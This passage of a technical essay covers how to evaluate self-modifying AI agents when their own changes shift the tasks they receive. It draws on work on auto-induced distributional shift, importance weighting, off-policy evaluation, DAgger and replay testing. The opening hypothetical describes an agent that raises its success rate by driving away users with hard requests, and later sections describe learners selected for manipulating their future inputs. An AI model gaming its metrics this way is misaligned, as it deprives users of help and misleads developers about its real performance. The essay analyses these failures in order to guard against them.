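The shift can be the reason a modification gets chosen, as well as a side effect of it. An agent that puts people off sending it hard tasks can raise its success rate, as an earlier example showed, and may outscore one that has really improved. Suppose half of the requests are easy and half are hard, and the agent solves 80% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones. One modification adds five points on both kinds, raising the success rate from 60% to 65%. Another adds no skill, but makes the agent so tiresome about hard requests that half of the people who have them go elsewhere. Of every 100 original requests, 75 remain, and the agent solves 50 of them, a success rate of 66.7%. A developer who tries each modification for a month and keeps the one with the higher rate will choose the second, even though nobody intended to drive people away.

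*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change in an algorithm's inputs that its own behavior causes. The term is broader than self-induced shift because an agent that never modifies itself can also change its inputs. An incentive for such a shift exists whenever the shift would improve performance. The incentive is hidden from a learner that would not learn to exploit it even with ample capacity and training. For instance, a recommender that learns only to predict the current click cannot learn that its choices affect who visits tomorrow, but a procedure that compares whole recommenders over longer periods can detect this effect.

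Krueger and colleagues built two simple "unit tests" in which a learner can improve its results either in the intended way or by changing its future inputs.

In the prediction test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so predicting zero for each minimizes the expected squared error at the current step. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step. This prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and eliminates the error from the other number's variance at the next step. A learner fails the test if it makes this prediction.

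In the cooperation test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The agent is supposed to care only about the current reward.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gives an immediate reward half a point higher than cooperating, so an agent that ignores the future should defect. But an agent that always cooperates gets 0 per round, while one that always defects gets −1/2. An agent that mostly cooperates has found the benefit of improving its own future situation, so it fails the test.

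Ordinary learning algorithms passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added meta-learning, in which an outer procedure adjusts or selects the learners. They used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. With large populations and frequent selection, the learners often failed, although neither the rewards nor the inner learning rule had changed. This is partly because the outer procedure measures performance over a longer period, but learners failed even when selection happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also exploits a correlation, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, and so is probably in a good position.

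The same correlation can mislead Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, even without an outer procedure. If both previous moves were equally common, defecting would look better by half a point. But an agent that mostly repeats itself cooperates mainly after cooperating and defects mainly after defecting, which can cancel the difference. With a specially chosen starting state and one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting, the agent settled into cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Without them, it always learned to defect, so the result shows only that the failure is possible.

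The toy recommender puts the incentive in a more realistic setting. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the system puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on something. Users who like the top article become more likely to return, and users who dislike it become less likely to. Seeing the article also increases a user's interest in that type. The system learns to predict clicks, and population-based training selects the systems with the highest accuracy.

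With selection, accuracy rose faster, the user population and users' interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated. Krueger and colleagues built the possibility of drift into the environment, so some drift occurred without selection too. They compared 20 runs with selection to 20 without, using matched random seeds, so it is reasonable to attribute the extra drift to selection. When runs were compared at the same accuracy, selection was associated with more drift only above 60%, apparently because less accurate systems couldn't exploit the incentive.

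Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. When a learner makes its environment easier, the next learner gets the benefit, so selection no longer favors the one that made the change. In the unit tests, context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary learning, though cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time in small populations with selection at every step. All the Q-learning runs passed. In the recommender, context swapping had no significant effect on drift. They think it was unsuitable because the copies of the environment had diverged, so what worked for one group of users could be wrong for another.

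Running a self-modifying agent's incumbent and candidate versions on the same tasks gives better protection. In the example of the tiresome agent, this test would have shown no gain, because neither version could choose its tasks. The incentive returns when a developer ranks versions by their success rates in live use. The developer should then assign users to versions at random and measure how many people leave and how many requests never arrive, as well as the share of tasks solved.

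## Reweighting old test results for a new mix of tasks

A developer who knew how often each kind of task would occur after adoption could correct the old test results by importance weighting, which gives more weight to the kinds that will become more common. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, used this method to fit statistical models under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. If a model can't match that relation exactly, its best fit depends on which inputs are common, so a model fitted to the old inputs may not be the best one for the new inputs, however much old data there is.

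Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, applied the same weights to validation, which is closer to what an acceptance test does. In one simulation they fitted straight lines to a curve, with training points centered on 1 and test points centered on 2. They chose among fitting methods by validating on held-out training points. The methods that ordinary validation chose had an average test error of 0.356. With weighted validation the error was 0.077, close to the 0.069 they got by choosing on the test points.

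### The identity and its conditions

As before, v(t) is B's expected score on task t, and p(t) and q(t) are the task's probabilities under D(A) and D(B). Multiplying and dividing by p(t) gives

S(B, D(B)) = Σ q(t) v(t) = Σ p(t) [q(t)/p(t)] v(t).

The last sum is an average over the old tasks in which task t counts w(t) = q(t)/p(t) times. This ratio is the importance weight. If B earns scores r₁, …, rₙ on n tasks sampled from D(A), the weighted average (1/n) Σ w(tᵢ) rᵢ therefore equals B's score on D(B) in expectation. The same weights work for A's scores. The identity is useful under three conditions:

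- B's expected score on a given task is the same before and after adoption.
- Every task that can occur under D(B) can also occur under D(A), since otherwise the ratio divides by zero.
- The weights are known.

In the earlier example, the second candidate, B, solves 90% of easy tasks and 35% of hard ones, while A solves 80% and 40%. The share of easy tasks falls from 80% to 20%, so each easy task gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and each hard task a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. Among 1,000 old tasks, B solves 720 of the 800 easy ones and 70 of the 200 hard ones, for a weighted score of (0.25 × 720 + 4 × 70)/1,000 = 46%. A solves 640 and 80, for a weighted score of 48%. The old results are enough to show that B's 7-point gain on the old mix would become a 2-point loss on the new one.

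### How much information is left

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because 200 hard tasks now determine most of the result. Suppose the scores are independent and all have the same variance σ². The weighted average Σwᵢrᵢ/Σwᵢ then has variance σ² Σwᵢ²/(Σwᵢ)², while a plain average of m tasks drawn from the new mix has variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ².

This m is the effective sample size. In the example, the weights add up to 800 × 0.25 + 200 × 4 = 1,000, and their squares add up to 50 + 3,200 = 3,250. That makes m equal to 1,000,000/3,250, or about 308, so the 1,000 old tasks give about as much information as 308 new ones. In large samples the formula is equivalent to n/(1 + Var(w)), and here the variance of the weights is 2.25.

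Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, criticize how freely people use this formula. Its usual derivation relies on several approximations, and its result depends only on the weights, even though the same weights can work well for estimating one quantity and badly for another. The formula does fairly well in this example. Calculating the variance of B's weighted score directly gives the equivalent of about 318 new tasks if we divide the weighted total by the sum of the weights, and about 261 if we divide it by n.

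The loss of precision matters for the decision. If A's and B's successes are independent within each kind of task, the tested gain of 7 points has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the candidate passes easily. The reweighted gain of −2 points has a standard error of about 3.9 points, so we can't tell whether the candidate is better or worse. Reducing that error to 1 point would take about 15,000 old tasks. A test designed for the new mix needs far fewer tasks. With 800 hard tasks and 200 easy ones, the standard error would be about 2.1 points.

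### Tasks the incumbent never received

Now suppose that a tenth of the work under B is database migrations, which nobody gave to A. The rest is split as before, so 18% of all tasks are easy and 72% are hard. Reweighting can't recover B's score on migrations, because there are no migration results to reweight. The old tasks contribute 0.18 × 90 + 0.72 × 35 = 41.4 points to B's overall score, and the migrations contribute anything from 0 to 10, so the overall score lies between 41.4% and 51.4%, a range that more old tasks would not narrow.

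The effect on the gain is twice as large, because B could score up to 100 points above or below A on migrations. Even the first candidate, which beats A by 10 points on both easy and hard tasks, now has a gain between −1 and +19.

The weights of the old tasks now average 0.9 instead of 1, because a tenth of the new work is missing from those tasks. Dividing by the sum of the weights, as is common, hides this gap. The second candidate's score is then 46% again, as if it handled migrations exactly as well as the other tasks.

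A kind of task that A receives very rarely causes almost as much trouble. If one old task in 1,000 is a migration, each migration has a weight of 100, and in a test of 1,000 tasks its result alone moves the score by 10 points. The effective sample size, calculated from the true probabilities, is about 79. But 37% of such tests would contain no migrations, and the effective sample size calculated from the tasks in one of those tests would be about 308, which makes the test look more reliable when it has missed the tasks that matter most.

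### When the weights vary too much

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, work out how the error depends on the weights when these are known exactly. Let M be the largest weight and E[w²] the average squared weight over the old distribution, which equals 1 + Var(w). For a fixed classifier, or here a fixed agent, the true failure rate exceeds the weighted estimate by at most

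2M ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 E[w²] ln(1/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For the example, with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 15 points, against 8 if the mix had not changed. The bound is loose, since it has to hold for any pattern of failures, but some dependence on the variance of the weights is unavoidable. An agent that fails every task has a true failure rate of 100%, yet its weighted estimate (dividing by n) is just the average weight in the sample, which varies around 1. Cortes and colleagues prove a matching lower bound from this case.

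The variance can be infinite even when every new task could have occurred before. In one of their examples, old and new inputs follow bell curves centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for the old inputs and 10 for the new. The old data cover the center well, but the most extreme of n old points gets a weight of order n^0.99, almost the total expected for the whole sample. For bell curves like these, the variance is finite only if the old standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the new one. In a related classification experiment, learning succeeded when the ratio was 0.75. At 0.3, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training points.

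An agent could face this problem if its tasks used to take about an hour and now range from minutes to weeks. The few longest old tasks would then largely determine the result. Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but biases it toward the old mix, and Cortes and colleagues warn that capping doesn't always help.

### Tasks that never repeat

The first two conditions are hard to meet together. B's expected score on a task stays the same only if the task's description covers everything that affects the score. But with that much detail, almost every task is unique, and the new ones don't appear in the old data. Broad kinds such as "easy" and "hard" recur, but the tasks within them can change. If the hard tasks that people give B are harder than the ones they gave A, B might solve only 25% of them instead of 35%. Its overall score would then be 38%, while reweighting predicts 46%.

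A wrong prediction doesn't show which condition failed. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, therefore treats the conditions as separate hypotheses. It does not conclude that the relation changed just because one weighting procedure failed.

The alternative is to generalize from similar tasks. A developer could use the old results to train a classifier that predicts from a task's description whether B will solve it, then apply the classifier to new tasks. The theory of domain adaptation covers this situation, in which a learner has labeled examples from an old distribution and only unlabeled ones from a new distribution. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that

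error on new tasks ≤ error on old tasks + h + J.

Here h is the largest change, from the old tasks to the new ones, in how often any two classifiers of the chosen type disagree. J is the smallest sum of old-task and new-task error that any single classifier of that type achieves. The bound does not assume covariate shift. Estimating h requires unlabeled tasks from both distributions, and the bound is useful only if J is small, which nobody can check without results on new tasks.

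The theorem uses h because total variation distance can't be estimated accurately from samples of arbitrary distributions. But estimating h also takes a lot of data. For a fairly simple type of classifier, with a VC dimension (a standard measure of flexibility) of 10, the theorem's allowance for sampling error is about 1.6 with 1,000 tasks from each distribution. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound then rules nothing out. With 100,000 tasks from each, the allowance is still about 0.2.

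*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that no algorithm can rely on just covariate shift and a small h, or on just covariate shift and a small J. In either case, for any algorithm and any sample size, there is a problem that satisfies the assumptions but on which the algorithm has an error rate of at least one half, with probability at least one half. A small h and a small J together are enough, with or without covariate shift.

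One of their examples places the inputs at evenly spaced points on a line. All old inputs are at odd-numbered points and have the label 0, while all new inputs are at even-numbered points and have the label 1. Covariate shift holds because no point changes its label. A classifier that splits the line at a threshold can barely separate the two sets, so h is tiny. Yet predicting the old label, 0, is wrong for every new input. Giving the even points a tiny probability in the old data would satisfy the second condition on importance weights, but a sample of realistic size would still contain none of them.

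Another pair of examples shows that reweighting can increase error. The learner sees the same labeled old data and unlabeled new data in both cases. In one, reweighting cuts the error on the new data from 100% to almost zero. In the other, it raises the error from zero to almost 100%, because the relation between input and label has changed in the region where the new data lie. The learner would need labeled new examples to determine which case it is in.

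### The new mix is unknown before adoption

Most applications of importance weighting start with a sample of new inputs. When Sugiyama and colleagues repeated their simulation with weights estimated from data, including 100 unlabeled points from the new distribution, the error was only slightly larger. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) estimates weights between age groups in income data. In one comparison, weighting kept about three quarters of the effective sample size and reduced the largest imbalance in any feature from 0.56 to 0.16 standard deviations. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) defines a language model's score for a given deployment mix, provided the test covers every kind of task in that mix.

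A self-modifying agent has no such sample when it decides, and running B on A's incoming work only produces more results on D(A). The agent therefore has to guess the weights, and a wrong guess can reverse the decision. If the developer expects the share of easy tasks to fall to 50%, the second candidate's reweighted gain is +2.5 points, but at the actual share of 20% it is −2 points.

The weights are known in advance when the agent's own actions are the only thing that changes. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, weight old observations by how much more likely the new policy is to take the same action, a ratio they can calculate from the two policies. They note that this assumes a stationary environment, so it doesn't cover users who respond to a better agent by bringing other tasks. (Weights for whole sequences of actions raise further problems.)

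### A worst case over a range of mixes

A developer can state a range of task mixes instead of guessing one, then find the lowest gain within that range. For benchmarks, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes the simpler approach of publishing scores reweighted for a few typical uses.

One natural range includes every mix in which no kind of task becomes more than k times as common as before. If k is 2, the share of hard tasks can rise from 20% to at most 40%. The second candidate gains 10 points on easy tasks and loses 5 on hard ones, so its worst gain is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = +4 points. At k = 4 the worst gain is −2, and the break-even point is k = 3.3. The developer no longer needs to predict the mix, only to be confident that hard tasks won't become more than 3.3 times as common. (These figures ignore sampling error, which a real test would have to subtract.)

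*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) shows how to estimate such limits when tasks have many attributes instead of two labels. The method estimates expected performance for each combination of attributes, then finds the worst-performing group that makes up at least a given share of the old data. This is the same problem, because a group with a share of 1/k becomes k times as common if all new tasks come from it. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) uses the same criterion to train models. In tests on wine quality, recidivism and other tasks, these models did well on groups they had not seen in training. A developer could therefore use the criterion to generate candidates as well as to test them.

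Untested kinds of task need a separate allowance. If they make up a share u of the new work, the worst gain is (1 − u) times the worst gain on the tested kinds, minus 100u points. For the second candidate with k = 2, the worst gain is negative once u exceeds 3.8%, which is a strict limit for an agent whose users keep finding new uses for it.

As with the advance bound, k and u have to come from outside the test. But they describe the work itself, so a developer who controls which agent gets which task can enforce them, for example by sending A the untested kinds of task and any hard tasks above the limit.

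## Predicting a modified agent's behaviour from old trajectories

To reweight old results for a new mix of tasks, a developer needs B's score on each kind of task, and the simplest way to get it is to run B on stored tasks. But some tasks can't be run again. A customer won't repeat last month's conversation, and a live database that the agent has already migrated can't be returned to its old state to test B. For these tasks, the developer has only the records of what A did. Predicting B's performance from them is hard even if the same tasks keep arriving and the environment responds to each action as before, because B's early actions can lead it into situations that A rarely or never reached.

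### Policies, trajectories and state occupancy

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language-model agent, an action is a message or a tool call, and the state is everything that affects what happens next, such as the conversation so far and the contents of the files. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. Its return is the total reward, which for a bug fix may be a single 1 or 0 at the end. An agent's state occupancy, occ(s), is the share of its steps it takes in state s.

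For example, a coding agent might first choose whether to write a script that reproduces the bug, and then attempt a fix. A writes the script in 10% of its runs, and B always does. With a script, A fixes 70% of bugs but B fixes only 50%, because it keeps polishing the script until time runs out. Without one, both would fix 60%. A's overall success rate is therefore 61%, and B's is 50%.

The table shows what happens to the success rate if B takes a single step and A does the rest.

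| State | Share of A's runs that reach it | Share of B's runs that reach it | Effect of B taking this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% | +9 points |
| Script written | 10% | 100% | −20 points |
| No script | 90% | 0% | 0 points |

The effects add up to 9 − 2 = +7 points when weighted by how often A reaches each state. The true difference is 9 − 20 = −11 points, which comes from weighting the effects by how often B reaches each state.

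The performance-difference lemma generalizes this calculation. Let T be the number of steps in a run, and let c(s) be the effect on the expected return if B takes the next step in state s and A finishes the run, compared with A doing both. (The state includes the number of steps taken so far.) Then

B's expected return − A's expected return = T Σ occ_B(s) c(s).

This follows from comparing a series of runs. In the first, A takes every step. In the second, B takes the first step and A takes the rest. In the third, B takes the first two steps, and so on until B takes them all. Each run adds the effect of one more step by B, in a state that B reached on its own. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) uses this argument to prove one of its theorems.

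The sum uses B's occupancy, but the old records contain states in proportion to A's. In the example, only 100 of 1,000 old runs include a script, so B's weakness gets a tenth of the weight it should have.

### How small errors compound

The gap can grow quickly with the length of a run. Suppose an agent replaces its model with a cheaper one trained to copy its recorded actions. On states from the old records, the copy makes a mistake 1% of the time. For runs of 100 steps, this test predicts one bad step per run. But suppose the first mistake takes the copy into unfamiliar states, where every later step also goes wrong. The chance that step i is bad is then 1 − 0.99ⁱ, and the expected number of bad steps is

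(1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general limit for such copies. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and the copy errs at rate m on the original's states, its total cost over T steps exceeds the original's by at most mT². In the example the limit is 100, which is uninformative because 100 steps can't cost more than that. With a mistake rate of 0.1%, the test predicts 0.1 bad steps, the actual expected number is 4.9 and the limit is 10. On some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

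How badly errors compound depends on how well the copy recovers. If it had a 20% chance of recovering after each bad step, the expected number of bad steps would fall from 37 to about 4.6. Ross and colleagues prove a corresponding result for a mistake rate m measured on the copy's own states. If the original could take over after any single mistake and limit the damage to u, the total extra damage is at most umT, which grows only in proportion to the run's length T.

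Language models have a specific weakness here because they read their own earlier output before each step. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more errors when their context contains their past errors. Asking them to check their work did not fully fix this. Showing them only the most recent turns helped a lot, but this only works for tasks that don't depend on older information. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarizes the findings as showing that the effect occurs regardless of model size but disappears when models reason before answering.

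An early case is OpenAI's book summarizer, which summarized passages, then summarized the summaries. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) point out that each new version had trained on summaries from a different model, so its own summaries were unfamiliar input. They expected this to matter most at the higher levels of summary, but didn't measure it systematically.

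### Training on the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects training data in the states that the learner actually reaches:

1. Run the current learner, perhaps letting the expert take some of the steps.
2. Ask the expert what it would have done in every state visited.
3. Add these answers to all the earlier data, retrain the learner and repeat.

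After a number of rounds roughly proportional to the length of a run, at least one of the learned policies does nearly as well on the states it visits as the best single policy does on all the collected data. The proof assumes a strongly convex training loss, which neural networks don't have, and an expert who is available throughout.

DAgger still helps with language models. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained small coding agents by choosing at random, on each turn, whether the agent or a stronger teacher acted. They chose the teacher less often over time, and the teacher labeled every state. The agents solved 27.3% and 29.8% of SWE-bench Verified, 3.9 and 3.6 points more than with the best alternative training method.

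Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, had the student start each task and an expert finish it. Training on the resulting runs raised success rates by a relative 13% to 14% over training on complete expert runs. They also measured the shift directly and found that the student's states moved further from the expert's as a run went on. Training on the student's own successful runs could make it considerably worse. Such runs can contain long stretches of nearly identical actions, which the student then learns to repeat.

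DAgger has to run the learner, so it doesn't work with old records alone. But an acceptance test can often run B too. If the environment can be reset, as with a copy of a code repository, the developer can run B from the start of each stored task. B then reaches its own states, so the measured gain includes the effect of any compounding errors on those tasks.

### Estimating performance from another agent's records

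Off-policy evaluation is for cases where B can't run. Its basic method extends importance weights from single tasks to whole trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the agent's action probabilities and the probabilities of the world's responses. The responses follow the same rules for both agents, so they cancel, and the weight of a trajectory is

w = [π_B(a₁|s₁)/π_A(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π_B(a_T|s_T)/π_A(a_T|s_T)],

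where π(a|s) is the probability that an agent takes action a in state s. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, describe this estimator and several refinements. The average of w times the return over A's runs is an unbiased estimate of B's expected return, provided that A's action probabilities are known and A had some chance of taking every action B might take.

Many modifications violate the second condition. If B has a new tool, A's records contain no calls to it. If the developer ran A at temperature 0, a setting that in theory makes a model always pick its most likely output, the records should contain no alternatives to those outputs.

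Per-step importance sampling weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step, since later actions can't affect earlier rewards. It makes the same assumptions as the basic method and has less variance. But when the agent gets only a single score at the end of a task, the two methods give the same estimate.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, which also reduces variance but biases the estimate toward the incumbent. With only one recorded run, the estimate is simply A's return on that run, whatever B would have done. The bias disappears as the number of runs grows.

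Doubly robust estimators start from a learned prediction of the return under B, then use importance weights to correct for the difference between predicted and observed rewards. If the weights are right, a poor prediction doesn't bias the estimate. The more accurate the prediction is, the less the weights have to correct. The recorded actions must still cover those B might take.

Marginalised estimators avoid the long product of ratios by using the ratio of the two agents' occupancies, occ_B(s, a)/occ_A(s, a), for each pair of state and action. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, explain that this works for long-run averages in a stationary process, and that A must have covered all the pairs B reaches. The benefit comes from different routes leading to the same state. If the state is an agent's full history, only one route leads to each state,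 and the occupancy ratio equals the product of ratios. Leaving most of the history out of the state is valid only if the omitted part affects neither agent's later actions, which is doubtful for a model that reads its whole history.

A developer can also learn a model of the world from the records and run B inside it. This requires no action probabilities, but it assumes that the model is accurate in the situations B encounters. Hanna and colleagues identify two sources of bias. The model has to extrapolate the results of actions missing from the data, and it may be of a type that can't represent the real world, an error that more data won't remove. They prove an upper bound on the bias, but it is too loose to use as a safety margin.

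### How fast the evidence runs out

The product of ratios is the main obstacle for long tasks. If the ratios at different steps are independent and have the same distribution, the average squared weight of a trajectory is the average squared ratio of one step raised to the power T, the number of steps. The effective sample size is roughly the number of records divided by this average squared weight (see the previous section).

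An average squared ratio of 1.1 per step corresponds to a modest change, for example if A chooses evenly between two actions and B chooses the first 66% of the time. After 50 steps the average squared weight is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. After 100 steps it is about 13,800, so 13,800 recorded runs of A would be roughly as useful as one run of B.

Changes to language-model agents can be far larger. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared an agent before and after reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). They took the trained agent's successful runs on terminal tasks and divided each run's probability under the trained agent by its probability under the old one. The natural logarithm of this ratio averaged about 228, which corresponds to a ratio of about 10⁹⁹. The old agent gave the individual actions only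 slightly lower probabilities than it gave its own, but these small differences compounded over each run.

A better estimator can't always solve the problem. Suppose A chooses at random between two actions at each of 20 steps, while B always chooses the first. Each sequence of actions leads to a different final state, and nothing is known about how the rewards of different sequences relate. A follows B's path in only one of every 2²⁰ runs on average, or about one in a million. A thousand records of A's runs will almost certainly not include that path, so they would look the same whether B always succeeds or always fails. Any estimate of B's performance will therefore be wrong by at least half the full reward range in one of those two cases.

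This lower bound depends on the paths never meeting. Chen and colleagues describe a more favorable result by Mehrabi and Wager for processes in which the influence of the starting state fades over time. If the average square of the occupancy ratio is finite, a doubly robust estimator with capped weights converges at the standard rate. Otherwise, it converges more slowly, and no estimator can converge faster across all processes that satisfy only this fading condition.

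*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on agents that answered questions, shopped online and did simulated science or household tasks. The trajectory weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Liu and colleagues used each method to rank versions of an agent, and measured the correlation with the true ranking. Importance sampling averaged −0.61, the doubly robust method −0.15, and their learned world model +0.82. Weighted importance sampling averaged +0.48, but a single run often had nearly all the weight, and they attribute some of the method's high scores to rounding errors that produced ties.

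The world model's result is promising, but it doesn't show that the method could replace an acceptance test. Most comparisons involved only five versions of one agent, which differed in how often they acted at random, from never to always. Telling these apart is much easier than detecting a two-point gain. The researchers also measured only the ranking, so the predicted success rates could be far off.

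### Adopting a change only with high confidence

Philip Thomas and colleagues turned off-policy evaluation into an acceptance rule in 2015. Their method, high-confidence policy improvement, has four steps:

1. Split the recorded runs into two sets.
2. Use the first set to choose a candidate, with as much searching as desired.
3. Use the second set to compute a lower bound on the candidate's expected return that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%.
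4. Adopt the candidate if the bound is at least as high as the required level, such as the incumbent's performance. Otherwise, return "no solution found" and keep the incumbent.

The second set, like the fresh tasks in the Statistical Gödel Machine, keeps luck in the search for a candidate from inflating the bound.

*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020), which Thomas co-wrote, compares three ways to compute the bound. A concentration inequality guarantees the chosen error rate without further assumptions about the shape of the data. In 100,000 simulated trials at each sample size, this bound was never wrong, but it was so conservative that it would reject many good candidates. A t-test gives a tighter bound by treating the average as normally distributed. Bootstrapping, which resamples the data to estimate the uncertainty, stayed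 close to the intended 5% error rate in the simulation. The paper calls the t-test and bootstrapping "semi-safe" because their true error rates can exceed the chosen one.

The amount of data needed depends mostly on the length of the runs. Suppose A succeeds 60% of the time, B would succeed 66% of the time, and the squared ratio averages 1.1 per step. The table shows roughly how many of A's runs the t-test would need before a typical 95% lower bound on B's success rate reached 60%.

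| Steps per run | Recorded runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 960 |
| 50 | 58,000 |
| 100 | 6.8 million |

These figures are calculated as if success were unrelated to the weights, which can only be approximately true. If the developer could run B directly, about 170 runs would be enough. With too few records, the estimate is usually too low because the rare runs with huge weights that it depends on are probably missing. The method therefore tends to fail by rejecting good candidates. This protects the incumbent's performance, but an agent with long tasks would hardly ever improve.

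Even a successful test covers only part of the self-induced shift, because it accounts for the new states that B reaches within a task but not for any change in the distribution of tasks.

High-confidence improvement works best when the candidate stays close to the incumbent by design. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies candidates that draw N answers from the incumbent model and keep the one that a scoring program ranks highest. Such a candidate is at most N times as likely as the incumbent to give any particular answer, so the importance weights can't exceed N. The paper's rule chooses the N with the highest lower bound on the gain, and keeps the incumbent if no bound is positive. This is useful because a larger N can do harm. In tests on school-level math problems, the average score of the chosen answers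 kept rising with N, while accuracy could peak and then fall.

Their method covers single answers. If an agent picked the better of two options at each of 50 steps, the average squared ratio would be 4/3 per step and about 1.8 million for the whole run, so a realistic number of records would be too few to evaluate even this small change.

A candidate can also defer to the incumbent wherever the evidence is weak. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) use half the data to find a set of policies that all perform nearly as well as the best one, then let a policy abstain on cases where these policies disagree. They show how to use this to improve safely on a baseline. Their theory covers a single yes-or-no decision per case, such as whether to give a treatment, so it doesn't address the growth of weights over a long run.

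### Replaying recorded conversations and tool calls

Developers often test a new version of an agent, B, by replaying records of the old version, A. In the simplest form, B reads a recorded history up to some turn and proposes the next action, which the developer scores. In a more ambitious form, the developer puts B's action into the record and assumes that the rest of the run would have gone as recorded. Both forms test B in states that A reached.

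Reusing old trajectories does no harm in some problems. *InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write rules for ordering stock, and tests each rule by simulating it on past demand. The rule affects how much stock is left, which the simulation recalculates, but not how many customers come. The system adopts a new rule only if a confidence interval shows an improvement over a baseline. Future demand may still differ from past demand, so the paper's guarantee is explicitly conditional on the simulated results carrying over to deployment.

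Coding agents are different because each command affects what the agent sees next. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how much this matters in about 900 runs on SWE-bench Verified. The experiment stopped a run 30% or 70% of the way through, rebuilt the files as they were at that point, and let a different model continue. As a control, the original model also continued from there.

When one model took over from another early in a run, only 3% to 8% of the later recorded states were still valid, depending on which model took over, compared with 34% to 39% after a late switch. In the controls, each model continued its own run from the early point. Only 27% of the later states matched the record for the smaller model, even though it ran at temperature 0, and 74% matched for the larger model. Small numerical differences in how the models ran apparently changed their output, so the record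 is an unreliable guide even to what the same agent would do again.

The experiment is weaker evidence about success rates, because it counted any difference between commands, even if two routes led to the same fix, and because the models solved at most 3% of the tasks on their own. Gonuguntla also tried to predict each switched run's result from the new model's own recorded run on the same task. These predictions missed all three successes and included two that didn't happen. Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that replay can miss real gains.

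A web agent's runs diverged just as quickly. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed the agent's first chosen action from the list of options and let the agent continue. At the next step, the agent chose the same action as in the original run only 28% of the time, and the pages reached in the two runs shared about half of their words.

A replay test can reject a better agent even when it scores each action accurately. Zhu and colleagues gave the agents from before and after reinforcement learning the same intermediate states, half from each agent's runs. The trained agent chose the better action in only 47% of states in a coding task and 43% in a navigation game, although it succeeded more often over complete runs. It was better at recovering from mistakes. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the tested step, the trained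 agent chose the better action in about two thirds of cases. From those states it went on to solve 38.5% of the coding tasks, against 22.9% for the untrained agent. Replaying A's smoother runs would rarely reveal this advantage. The advantage also shrank or reversed when the agents had few turns, so an acceptance test should use the same turn limit as deployment.

Restoring the environment and letting an agent continue live from there, as Gonuguntla did, avoids the false assumption that the rest of the record still applies. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) gives conditions under which this kind of branching correctly measures the effect of one action. The restored copy must preserve everything that influences the outcome, including what the agent can't see, and the agent's random choices must not depend on that hidden information. If A finishes the run, the result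 estimates c(s) in the performance-difference lemma. But the branches start from states A reached, so averaging them weights c(s) wrongly, as in the example of the bug-reproducing script. Measuring the whole difference requires running B from the beginning.

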